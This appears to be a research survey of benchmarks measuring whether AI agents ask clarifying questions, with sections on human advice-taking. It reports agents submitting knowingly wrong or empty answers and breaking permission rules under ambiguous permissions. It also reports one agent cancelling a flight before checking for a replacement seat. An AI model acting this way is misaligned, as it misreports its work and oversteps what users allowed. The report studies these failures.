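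The pass rates make the agents look worse at asking than the recall figures do, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. If Opus 4.6 had a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, independently, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts on 36% of tasks, close to its actual score of 39%. Requiring an agent to resolve every blocker is fair when one wrong definition would spoil a report, but it means that modest changes in recall produce large changes in the score.

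Newer models do much better. In the paper's later results, GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the software tasks and resolved 55% of their blockers, while GPT-5.4 had passed only 1% of the tasks. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the top scores in early December 2026 were 79.7% for Muse Wonder 1.0, 77.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 76.0% for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 59.0%. These figures appear to be pass@3 over all 300 tasks, with margins of 4 to 5.5 points.

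Scores on the leaderboard and in the paper aren't directly comparable. Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard and 24% in the paper, while GPT-5.4 scores about the same in both (9.7% and 9%). But scores have clearly improved within the leaderboard, and the paper's conclusion that no leading model recovers more than a fraction of its full-information performance is out of date. More capable models have not stopped asking for missing information, at least on these tasks.

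An agent can score 80% and still miss many gaps. If it had an independent 80% chance of resolving each blocker and made no other mistakes, its pass@3 would be 79%, but it would finish only 41% of tasks correctly on a single attempt, which is what most users get. It would also help to test the newest models with nobody to ask, because Scale used its reference models to check that guessing fails, and a stronger model might infer some of the answers. Developers could also have trained on the two thirds of tasks that are public. Separate scores for the 100 private tasks would help to rule that out.

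A more capable model can be much better at challenging a false premise in a request but hardly better at asking for missing information. Huang and colleagues tested untrained Qwen3 models of three sizes on questions with a false premise and questions with a missing condition. Between the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) and the largest (8 billion), the share of false-premise questions on which the model cleared up everything it needed to know rose from 27% to 52%. On questions with a missing condition, that share barely changed, from 25% to 26%, although accuracy rose from 32% to 45%.

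### How agents fail

Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed attempts into types to find out at which step the agents went wrong. The model was highly consistent when it repeated the sorting, but that doesn't show it was accurate, and the researchers checked its accuracy only by reviewing random samples.

The GPT models mostly failed to notice the gaps. They asked between one and two questions per task, and on database tasks more than three quarters of their reasoning failures came from applying a wrong belief. In one case, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but searched for any badge. In another, the model used a column called economic_resilience in its query even though the documentation said the column did not exist in the live database. Giving these models someone to ask barely changed this pattern.

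Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more often but less precisely. It asked the simulated colleague an average of 6.6 questions per database task, and about two thirds of them matched no blocker.

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. In one typical case, it reasoned that a database task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. According to Scale's summary of the findings, this accounted for 45% of Claude's "alignment failures", meaning attempts in which the agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up. That is nine attempts out of 20, and the agent had nobody to ask in any of them, so they don't show a failure to use available help.

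The attempts with ask_human() are more informative. In eight of its 20 alignment failures in these attempts, Opus 4.6 submitted an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong. GPT-5.3-Codex did so in 12 of 34 and Gemini in 11 of 35. According to the researchers' manual review, Claude was the only model to state that a task was infeasible.

These patterns call for different remedies. In the formula for the ask rate (g × n × d), the GPT models had a low n, the chance of noticing a gap. A reminder to ask would do little for an agent that hasn't noticed a gap. Opus 4.6 had at least some trouble with d, the chance of asking about a gap it had noticed. Gemini worded and targeted its questions poorly, which the formula doesn't measure.

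### Training models to ask

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to try to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better. The model earned 0.3 for every question that matched a blocker and lost 0.1 for every question that was irrelevant or repeated one it had already resolved. At the end of the task, it earned a bonus equal to the share of blockers it had found. The researchers trained it on 120 tasks of one kind, either software or databases, then tested it on 30 other tasks of each kind.

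These numbers strongly favour asking. On a task with four blockers, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 plus 0.25 for coverage, or 0.55 in total. A miss loses only 0.1, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new blocker. The agent gets no reward for solving the task, so any improvement in the pass rate is a by-product of better questions.

A chart in the April version of Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues' *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* shows that Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% on database tasks and from 4% to 21% on software tasks. Pass@3 rose from 11% to 24% on database tasks and from 1% to 7% on software tasks. With 30 test tasks of each kind, the Pass@3 gains amount to about four database tasks and two software tasks.

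Some of the improvement carried over between the two kinds of task. A model trained only on software reached an Ask-F1 of about 30% on databases, and one trained only on databases reached about 12% on software. These gains are a little under half of those from training on the same kind of task. The paper concludes that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve by itself. The transfer suggests that it learned something general, and the rise in precision shows that it wasn't merely asking more questions.

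But every task in training and testing had at least three blockers, so the model was never given a task that needed no questions. It may have learned that something is always missing. The researchers could easily check this by giving the trained model the original, complete tasks and counting its questions.

*CLEAT* describes a training method that rewards a question only if the answer improves the result. At a given point in a conversation, the agent completes the task several times after asking a particular question and several times after simply carrying on. The value of the question is the difference between the average results:

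value of asking = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

An agent that carries on without asking may still ask something later, so the comparison measures what this question adds to what the agent would otherwise have done. The value also depends on how well the agent uses answers. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that in effect predict a coin toss and can ask for the outcome. Without asking, both are right half the time. One agent follows the answer and is then always right, so the question is worth 0.5 to it, but the question is worth nothing to the other agent because it ignores the answer.

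As an agent learns, a question becomes more valuable if the agent gets better at using the answer, and less valuable if it gets better at managing without it. *CLEAT* therefore keeps measuring these values during training and updates a small second model that predicts them. When the researchers stopped updating that model, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points on the six tests they tried.

The full method compares the same task with and without the question. After training with it, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model correctly judged whether to ask a question for 84% of the IN3 instructions, up from 66%. Training on demonstrations raised the score to 77%, while a standard method that rewarded only the final result left it at 66%. The full method has only worked with simulated users so far. It requires replaying the same conversation many times with a user who wants exactly the same thing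 each time, which is hard to arrange with real people.

### The same models in commercial harnesses

HiL-Bench's standard set-up encourages agents to ask for help. The system prompt in SWE-agent tells them that a knowledgeable colleague is available and that they should ask when they can't resolve something from the environment. Commercial harnesses have their own instructions and tools for asking, which may work differently.

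*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in several agent harnesses, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. With the default settings, pass@3 was 7% in Codex and 3% in Claude Code. The agents rarely used the built-in tools for asking questions. In some cases, the harness strongly discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had moved from planning to doing the work.

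The researchers then added a file of detailed guidance on when and how to ask, strengthened the system prompt, and supplied the benchmark's own ask_human() tool alongside the built-in one. Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. Because the researchers made all three changes at once, the main comparison can't show how much each contributed.

One of the variants told the agent that it must ask questions, that it would fail the task if it didn't, and that it must not infer answers from the code. Codex went from 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7, and its pass rate rose from 7% to 53%. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt and reached 12%. It responded better when the guidance no longer let an agent skip a question if it believed the code contained the answer. That change improved Claude Code's pass rate by 22%, which must be a relative gain, since its best score was 15%. The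 same change didn't help Codex, which was already asking about as many questions as it was going to.

Every task in HiL-Bench requires several questions, so telling an agent that it will fail unless it asks is accurate there. In an office where most requests are complete, the same instruction might lead it to ask many needless questions. The rise to 53% shows that GPT-5.5 can find many of the gaps when told it must ask, but not that developers should put such an instruction in their products.

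These results undercut the original paper's claim that poor help-seeking is a flaw of the model. Trinh and colleagues base this claim on each model family failing in similar ways on software and databases, but all of those runs used the same harness. GPT-5.5 scored 29% in SWE-agent, 7% in Codex with default settings and 53% in Codex with strong instructions. That 46-point range is wider than the range between models in the paper's full results, which is 4% to 29%.

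The comparison across harnesses is approximate. The Codex scores correspond to 11 and 80 tasks out of 150, so *HiL-Dynamics* probably used only half of the benchmark. Which half it used matters little for GPT-5.5, which scored 32% on software and 27% on databases in SWE-agent, but more for Opus 4.7, which scored 15% and 39%. The improved Claude Code did no better than SWE-agent if *HiL-Dynamics* used the software half, and much worse if it used the database half.

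The leaderboard shows that models differ even in the same harness, so the model clearly matters. But *HiL-Dynamics* can't fully separate the model's effect from the harness's, because each commercial harness ran a different model. The reason Claude Code seldom asks could be Opus 4.7, Anthropic's instructions, or both. To find out, someone would have to run each model in each harness with the same guidance. Until then, an organisation that wants to know how often its agents will ask has to test them in the set-up it uses.

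### How the test differs from real work

In real work, many tasks need no question at all. On HiL-Bench's database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about 4.5 questions per task, 2.4 relevant and 2.1 irrelevant, for a precision of 54%. If only 40% of an organisation's tasks had gaps like these, and the agent asked the same 2.1 irrelevant questions on every task, its precision would fall to 32%. It might well ask fewer on complete tasks, but the benchmark doesn't test this. It could do so by including the original tasks, with ask_human() available and nothing missing.

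The score also weights every blocker equally. An agent gets as much credit for asking about the format of a warning message as for asking who should have administrator rights, although a mistake about administrator rights could do far more damage. The timing of a question doesn't affect the score either, so an agent that asks after an hour of wasted work gets the same credit as one that asks before it.

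Whether a question counts as good also depends on the registry. If an agent spots a real problem that the annotators overlooked, the tool's reply marks the question as irrelevant and the agent's precision falls. These replies also give the agent information that a real colleague wouldn't. An agent unsure whether something is a genuine gap can ask a narrow question and learn from the reply whether the test's designers put a blocker there.

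Finally, the simulated colleague always knows the answer, replies at once and never gets tired of questions. In the inequality, h is 1 and c is 0, so an agent that cared only about passing should ask about anything it wasn't certain of. Only precision discourages this, and it doesn't affect whether the agent passes. Scale could test how agents cope with a less ideal colleague by having ask_human() occasionally reply "I don't know", give an answer that conflicts with the database, or take an hour to respond.

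## Which questions matter and when they must be asked

HiL-Bench gives an agent the same credit for every gap it asks about, but the agent can fill some gaps without asking. If a manager doesn't name a file format and all the earlier reports are spreadsheets, the agent will probably choose the right format. Researchers can identify such gaps by removing a fact from a task, giving the agent nobody to ask, and counting how often it still succeeds.

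### How LHAW sorts gaps

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, did this with tasks from three benchmarks: SWE-Bench Pro, TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated software company) and MCP-Atlas (tasks that require external tools). They kept tasks that agents could do at least partly with complete instructions. A language model picked out the separate facts in each task, and the researchers' software removed one or two of them. The resulting 285 variants lack one or more of four kinds of information:

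- Goal: what to produce. "Write the summary" doesn't say what to summarise or for whom.
- Constraint: the limits and methods to apply. "List top customers" doesn't say whether to rank them by revenue or by number of orders.
- Input: where the material is. "Use the latest dataset" doesn't say which dataset or where to find it.
- Context: background that the person takes for granted. "Send the report to the team" doesn't say which team.

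Agents then attempted each variant several times without being able to ask anyone for input. If every attempt failed, the variant is "outcome-critical". If some succeeded but the end results differed, it is "divergent", and if all reached the same successful result, it is "benign". Removing a fact can turn a request into a different but clear one, as when a request for all users aged 18 to 34 loses the age range and becomes a request for all users. A language model checked for such cases, and the researchers discarded them.

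Asking helped mainly with the outcome-critical variants. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14% of them without help and 70% when it could question a simulated user. Its score rose only from 73% to 77% on divergent variants and from 90% to 100% on benign ones. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on benign variants when it could ask, by two tasks out of 20.

These classes depend on which agent makes the attempts. With nobody to ask, GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical variants from SWE-Bench Pro, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them. A fixed list of critical gaps would go out of date as models improve, so evaluators need to repeat the attempts with each new model. They should also run more than three attempts per variant, because an agent with a one in three chance of success fails three times in a row 30% of the time.

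In the ask-or-guess inequality, LHAW's classes roughly indicate p, the agent's chance of getting by without the answer, but they don't measure L, the loss from a wrong guess. The facts Pu and colleagues give as examples include the shade of blue for a spreadsheet heading and the instruction to calculate employees' earnings, and a failure over either would count the same.

Replacing a fact with vague wording can hurt an agent's performance more than leaving the fact out. On TheAgentCompany tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% of variants when the fact was absent, but only 19% when a phrase such as "the file" replaced it. The researchers suggest that a vague phrase leads agents to make confident assumptions, whereas an omission is easier to notice.

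Models also differed in how many questions they asked to get a similar benefit. On MCP-Atlas, being able to ask raised pass@3 by 32 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by 31 for Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.2 asked about 1.7 questions per attempt and Opus 0.8. Models can also ask less when the user is busy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when its instructions said that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when they said that the user was very busy. It asked most often on outcome-critical variants with the attentive user (0.99 questions per attempt) and least often on benign variants with the busy one (0.22).

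Sonnet's questions helped the busy user less than the attentive one, raising the average share of checks Sonnet passed by 17 points rather than 26. One sentence in the instructions can therefore halve an agent's ask rate, and some of the questions it skips will be useful.

### Supplying the missing fact at different times

In May 2026, Gulati and colleagues used 84 of the LHAW variants to measure how quickly an answer loses its value. They controlled when the answer arrived, so the results don't depend on whether an agent notices the gap. The experiment had four steps:

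1. Run each model on the complete task three times and record the average number of actions it takes.
2. Give the model the incomplete task, with no way to ask questions.
3. After 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions, insert a message from the user that supplies the missing fact, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."
4. Make three attempts at each timing and record whether at least one succeeds.

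They also ran each model with the fact present from the start and with the fact never supplied. The experiment used four models, one of them only on MCP-Atlas, for a total of 6,048 runs. The table shows pass@3 for the combinations with the clearest results. A "pair" is one variant attempted by one model.

| When the fact arrived | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | SWE-Bench Pro, input |
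|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| After 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Number of pairs | 18 | 28 | 21 | 31 | 24 |

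On MCP-Atlas, models that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as those that knew it from the start, but models that learned it at 70% did no better than those that never learned it. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means after the first action or, in the longest tasks, the second. In one example, the user wants a spreadsheet-friendly file and the models assume JSON. A message early in the task prevents this, but if it comes halfway through, two of the three models have to discard three to five actions.

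The paper concludes that goals need early clarification, while answers about inputs stay useful until about halfway. The input curve is flatter, but mostly because answers about inputs helped less to begin with. Compared with never supplying the fact, the benefit of supplying it 10% of the way through was 0.38 for goals and 0.13 for inputs. At 30%, the benefits were 0.10 and 0.03, about three quarters lower in both cases.

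These curves are based on small samples. Of the 18 goal pairs on MCP-Atlas, 14 succeeded when the missing fact was supplied 10% of the way through, nine at 30% and seven at 70%. The pairs also aren't independent, because several models attempted the same variants. In the paper's significance tests, supplying the fact helped reliably only on outcome-critical variants with a missing goal or constraint, and only up to the 30% point.

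Some of the paper's figures contradict the abstract's stronger claim that clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that got the fact 90% of the way through did better than agents that never got it, whether it concerned the goal (0.71 against 0.46), a constraint (0.68 against 0.56) or an input (0.75 against 0.63). The clearest support for the claim comes from MCP-Atlas, where agents that got an input fact at 90% did worse than agents that never got it (0.25 against 0.33), a difference of about two pairs.

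The SWE-Bench Pro results may overstate the value of late answers, because in some tasks the agent took a single action and all five messages arrived after it. Still, late answers could plausibly help more with code, since an agent can revise a program until it submits it. A late question is usually better than none if the agent can still change the work.

Gulati and colleagues express the loss of value as a limit:

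value of the answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing fact, and the formula assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. In the earlier sales report example with four possible breakdowns, guessing loses 75 minutes on average. Once 60% of the work depends on the guess, an answer can save at most 30 minutes, so a five-minute question is still worthwhile. Asking stops being worthwhile only when more than about 93% of the work depends on the guess.

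The researchers also let three models decide when to ask in 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks, though the instructions warned that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

The paper concludes that no model asks at the best time. But on these same tasks, it made no reliable difference when the goal was supplied, because the models rarely succeeded even with complete instructions. The evidence for an early deadline comes mainly from MCP-Atlas. An agent may also need to explore before it can notice missing information, as HiL-Bench showed when Opus 4.6 had no access to the database. It would be fairer to measure lateness from when the agent first sees evidence that information is missing.

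### Unclear permissions

Some gaps in information don't stop an agent from finishing a task, but leave it unsure what it is allowed to do. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested such gaps alongside unclear goals and context. Each of its 48 tasks has seven versions: a complete one, and two for each of the three kinds of information, one where that information is ambiguous and one where it is missing. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

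In AM-Bench, a constraint is a rule about permission, such as which data the agent may open, whereas LHAW's constraints are mostly thresholds and methods. With complete instructions, agents finished the task in 77% of runs and broke a rule in about 1%. The table shows the results when something was unclear.

| What was unclear | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Asked for clarification |
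|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Permission, ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Permission, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Agents asked most often when they didn't know what to produce, and least often when they could finish the task by breaking a rule. A missing goal gets in the way of the work, but nothing in the task forces an agent to stop when its permissions are unclear.

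The bottom row overstates the problem. In one of these tasks, about scheduling a meeting, the complete version forbids the agent to open protected profiles. The version with the permission missing replaces that ban with an instruction to use any readiness or validation material that seems useful, so an agent that follows it breaks a rule it has never seen. The ambiguous version is fairer evidence. It still forbids "clearly credential-bearing or secret material", but describes the profile as a way to confirm the limits of the final submission. When permissions were ambiguous in this way, agents broke the rules in more than half of runs and asked in about 6%.

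Nobody answered the agents' questions, and Codex, one of the four harnesses, ran in a non-interactive mode with approvals switched off. Agents might ask more often in a product designed for users to reply. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same system's average on the complete task. The share of runs in which the agent finished the task and followed the rules rose by 24 percentage points when goals were missing, but by only about three when permissions were unclear, because agents rarely asked in those runs.

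An overall ask rate can hide a decline in questions about permission. Across the six incomplete versions, agents asked in an average of 13.8% of runs. If they had never asked when permissions were unclear, the average would still have been about 12%.

### Facts that only the user knows

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026), from Apple and Ohio State University, tests whether agents can distinguish what they can work out about a user from what they have to ask. It gives agents a simulated iPhone, a log of 3,051 past events in the life of an invented user, and a way to ask that user questions. The 130 tasks leave out details that are either "inferable" from the log or "ask-only". For example, if the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past bookings identify the restaurant, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests.

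Agents asked for fewer than half of the facts they could get only by asking. Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall, at 44.3%, and the other six models ranged from 11% to 26%. Between 60% and 77% of the facts agents requested were ones they needed to ask for. Opus 5 carried out 92% of the required operations but got every detail right in only 48% of tasks.

Some agents overlooked the gap. One agent booking a round trip accepted the travel dates that the app had filled in and never treated them as a choice. Others noticed the gap and guessed. Qwen3.8-27B often considered whether to ask in its reasoning, then made an assumption instead. The test used answers that differed from the apps' defaults where possible, so accepting a default will be right more often in ordinary life than it was here.

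Agents asked more questions when something blocked them. When the user's preferred option was unavailable, they asked 2.3 times as many as usual. This fits the AM-Bench results, in which agents asked more about missing goals than about permissions.

Giving an agent more information about its user can stop it from asking necessary questions as well as needless ones. Agents given the full log asked less than agents given no log, and a larger share of their questions were necessary. But Qwen3.8-27B's recall of ask-only facts fell from 33.6% to 21.2%, even though the log contained none of those facts. A company that gave its agents a memory of past sessions might therefore see them ask less and guess users' habits better, while they missed more of the facts that only the user knows.

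### What extra questions buy

Ning and colleagues also told agents to look for gaps and ask about them before starting work. Claude Sonnet 5's recall rose from 26% to 85%, and the share of tasks it got entirely right rose from 39% to 54%, but its precision fell from 60% to 42.5%. These percentages imply that it obtained about 67 more ask-only facts by making about 178 more requests, or 2.7 requests per fact. At five minutes per request, the extra questions are worthwhile if a wrong guess takes more than about 13 minutes to fix, assuming the agent would otherwise guess wrong.

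*Beyond Correctness* told Claude Opus 4.8 to ask a fixed number of questions before submitting a database query, on 171 tasks that averaged 3.6 ambiguities each. The share of queries that gave the right result was 64.9% with two questions and 88.9% with ten.

Many of the extra questions were of little use. When told to ask ten questions, the agent asked about 9.5, of which 4.8 concerned a known ambiguity, 2.9 concerned something unimportant and 1.8 were ones the user couldn't answer. Since the tasks had fewer than four ambiguities on average, some of the relevant questions must have overlapped. Going from two questions to ten produced one more correct query for about every 31 extra questions. If each question takes five minutes, the extra questions are worthwhile only if a wrong query wastes more than about two and a half hours. The benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks, because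 the researchers kept only tasks that the agent could solve once it had all the answers.

Choosing questions well matters as much as asking more of them. When the agent could decide how many questions to ask, it asked 2.3 on average and got 74.3% of queries right, about nine percentage points more than when it had to ask two. But it left at least one ambiguity unaddressed in more than half of the queries it got right.

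The agent also dropped questions it had already thought of. When told to plan its questions in advance, it planned 4.1 per task and asked 3.3. The researchers then changed the harness so that the agent couldn't submit a query until it had asked or deliberately discarded every planned question. The share of ambiguities it asked about rose from 81% to 88%, and accuracy rose from 79.5% to 81.3%. On a second set of 225 tasks, the same change raised that share from 79% to 85%, but accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.1%, so asking about more ambiguities doesn't guarantee more correct results.

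Such plans could help explain a falling ask rate. If a new model plans as many questions as its predecessor but asks fewer of them, it still notices the gaps but has become less inclined to ask about them. If its plans get shorter, it may need fewer answers or notice fewer gaps. Evaluators can tell which by giving it tasks with known gaps.

### Decisions that belong to a person

*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chat assistants leave important decisions to the user. For each of six behaviours, one language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users and another scored the assistants' replies, deducting points for specific faults. The 20 models tested averaged 12.8% for asking clarifying questions and 38.7% for leaving important decisions to the user.

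In the deferral tests, a user asks the assistant to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on the answer. The typical reply expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models averaged 61% of the available points for deferring, and OpenAI's averaged 21%. A model that asks questions doesn't necessarily leave decisions to the user. For example, GPT-4.1 earned about a third of the points for clarifying questions but only 3.5% for deferring.

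The models tested are now old, and the test looks only at single chat replies, so its scores are weak evidence of how often current agents defer. Its standard is also debatable. The simulated users explicitly ask the assistant to decide for them, giving reasons such as stress, and some people would consider it more respectful to do as they ask. Sturgeon and colleagues count making the decision as a fault because the assistant knows few details and the stakes are high.

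The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% for asking clarifying questions, far above any other model, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the user's message, such as a word limit. A fair comparison between two models therefore requires identical prompts.

For agents, the practical question is whether they stop before they act. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail. The agent should complete one task in each pair, but refuse or ask on the other because of one of eight problems. The agent can spot five of these before it starts: a missing parameter, an ambiguous action, conflicting constraints, high stakes and insufficient tools. The other three emerge during the work: a failing tool, conflicting evidence and a new risk.

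An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks in a pair correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. Unlike HiL-Bench, this design penalises an agent that stops when nothing is wrong. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Liu and colleagues found that the ability to judge when to act and when to refuse was largely independent of the ability to solve tasks, so newer models won't necessarily do better.

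Agents sometimes raised a problem only after acting. When told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, some cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat, and then reported the problem, leaving the traveller without a booking. The benchmark checks the record of tool calls as well as the final reply, so it detects this failure, which a count of questions would miss.

The benchmark treats refusing and asking as equally correct, so it can't show whether an agent brings the right decision to the right person. An organisation could test this by listing in advance the decisions it reserves for people, such as whether to send figures to the board, and checking whether its agents ever make one of those decisions themselves.

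### Weighting questions by stakes

Where Ask-F1 counts every gap equally, a stakes-weighted recall would give each gap a weight, w, equal to the loss that an answer prevents on average:

w = (h − p)L

stakes-weighted recall = total weight of the gaps resolved by asking / total weight of all gaps

As before, h is the person's chance of answering correctly, p is the agent's chance of guessing correctly, and L is the loss from a wrong choice.

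In an invented example, a manager's request for a set of customer reports has ten gaps. Eight concern layout. The agent has a 50% chance of guessing each of these correctly, and a wrong guess takes 60 minutes to fix. The other two concern which outside partners may see customers' personal data. The agent has an 80% chance of guessing each of these correctly, but a wrong guess takes 10,000 minutes to deal with. If the manager always knows the answer, each layout gap has a weight of 30 minutes and each data gap a weight of 2,000 minutes, for a total of 4,240 minutes.

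Two agents each ask eight questions, six of them relevant. Agent A's relevant questions cover six layout gaps, while agent B's cover four layout gaps and both data gaps.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| Question precision | 75% | 75% |
| Ask-F1 | 67% | 67% |
| Stakes-weighted recall | 4% | 97% |
| Expected loss from the remaining gaps | 4,060 minutes | 120 minutes |

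The two agents have the same Ask-F1, but agent A leaves an expected loss about 34 times as large as the other agent's. The data questions deserve priority, even though the agent is more confident about them than about the layout, because the possible loss is much greater.

To use such a score, evaluators would have to estimate the weights before they see any results. They could measure p by running the agent with nobody to ask, as in LHAW, but people who understand the consequences of a mistake have to estimate L. When comparing two models, evaluators should keep the same L for each gap but measure p separately, so that a model that can work out more of the answers isn't penalised for asking less. Evaluators should give credit only for questions asked before the action they concern.

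The formula doesn't suit decisions that an organisation reserves for people. If the agent would nearly always choose what the manager would choose, p is close to 1 and the weight is close to zero, even though the decision isn't the agent's to make. Evaluators should report these cases separately.

Weighting also makes a test more sensitive to chance. In the illustration, two gaps carry 94% of the weight, so agent B's 97% depends almost entirely on two questions. A useful test would need many high-stakes gaps and should also report ordinary recall.

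## How people weigh advice

An agent that asks a question may still ignore the answer. People do the same with advice. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how far a person's judgement moves after they hear someone else's opinion.

### The judge-advisor experiment

In a judge-advisor system, a person (the "judge") estimates a number, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final estimate. Suppose a sales manager expects 100 orders next month, a colleague expects 140, and the manager settles on 112. The weight of advice is the distance the manager moved, as a fraction of the distance to the colleague's estimate:

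weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (112 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.30

A weight of 0 means the judge kept the first estimate, 1 means the judge adopted the advice, and 0.5 means the judge averaged the two.

In a typical study, *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), thirty students guessed the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again, with their own guess and another student's, and could revise their answer. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. The other students' guesses were slightly better than their own, with an average error of 50 years against 56, but the mean weight of advice was only 0.27. Researchers call this egocentric discounting, which means giving one's own first opinion more weight than its accuracy justifies.

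### Where the measure fails

The formula works poorly when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the colleague had said 102 and the manager had moved from 100 to 105, the weight would be 2.5. If the manager had moved to 97 instead, it would be −1.5. If the colleague had also said 100, the weight would be undefined. Close advice can also make a judge more confident without changing the estimate, and the formula then gives a weight of zero, which wrongly implies that the advice had no influence.

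Researchers usually set weights outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end or discard them. Both choices can affect the results. With the first method, a judge who moves away from the advice gets a zero, the same as one who ignores it, and this raises the average. Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, discarded outliers in three experiments in which participants estimated the calories in dishes. In the first, their rule removed every weight above 0.67, including any judgement in which a participant fully adopted the advice. They report that judges gave more weight to distant advice than to close advice, but that this result reversed in two of the three experiments when they excluded nothing.

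Different habits can also produce the same average. The mean weight is 0.30 if everyone in a group moves 30% of the way toward the advice, and also if 40% ignore it and 60% average it with their own estimate. In Yaniv's experiment, 58% of the weights were between 0 and 0.3, 20% were between 0.4 and 0.6, and 22% were 0.7 or more. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) summarises four experiments by Soll and Larrick in which judges picked one of the two estimates in close to half of the cases and averaged them in about a fifth. For a manager who corrects an agent ten times, it matters a great deal whether the agent moves 30% of the way each time or follows three corrections and ignores seven, though the mean weight is 0.30 in both cases.

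### How far people move on average

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found a pooled weight of advice of 0.39. Weights varied widely between studies, for example from 0.16 for estimates of life expectancy in different countries to 0.71 for a car purchase. The true average may be below 0.39, because the researchers found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the literature.

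The description of the advisor made the clearest difference to how far judges moved towards the advice. They moved 32% of the way when the description suggested a low-quality advisor, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it made the advisor sound well qualified. The paper's regression finds a significant difference between the first two figures, but its discussion treats them as the same.

Age, gender and the individualism of the judges' country did not predict how much weight they gave to advice. Whether judges received advice automatically or could choose to see it made no difference, nor did whether it came from one person or several, although few studies varied either factor. Paying judges for accuracy also made no difference once the analysis controlled for other influences. Judges' average confidence was not a significant predictor either, which is surprising given the experiments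 on confidence described below. A comparison across studies may be too crude to detect its effect, since a study of calorie estimates and a study of car prices differ in many ways besides participants' confidence.

Bailey and colleagues also conclude that the advisor's perceived accuracy mattered and actual accuracy didn't. That conclusion is weak, because they could classify actual accuracy for only 35% of the results and left this factor out of the combined analysis. When judges knew nothing special about the advisor, they moved 55% of the way toward the advice on subjective or uncertain questions, such as a sales forecast, and 35% on questions with a definite answer.

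The meta-analysis didn't examine the judge's own expertise, which is the most relevant influence for an agent that is becoming more capable. Evidence on this has to come from individual experiments.

### Knowledge, experience and difficulty

Yaniv split his 30 students in half by how accurate their first guesses were. The more knowledgeable half gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the other half 0.33. Advice reduced the average error from 46 to 39 years among the more knowledgeable students and from 66 to 51 among the rest.

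In a second experiment with 48 students, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from the student's own guess. He did this by choosing the advice from 120 real guesses that earlier participants had made.

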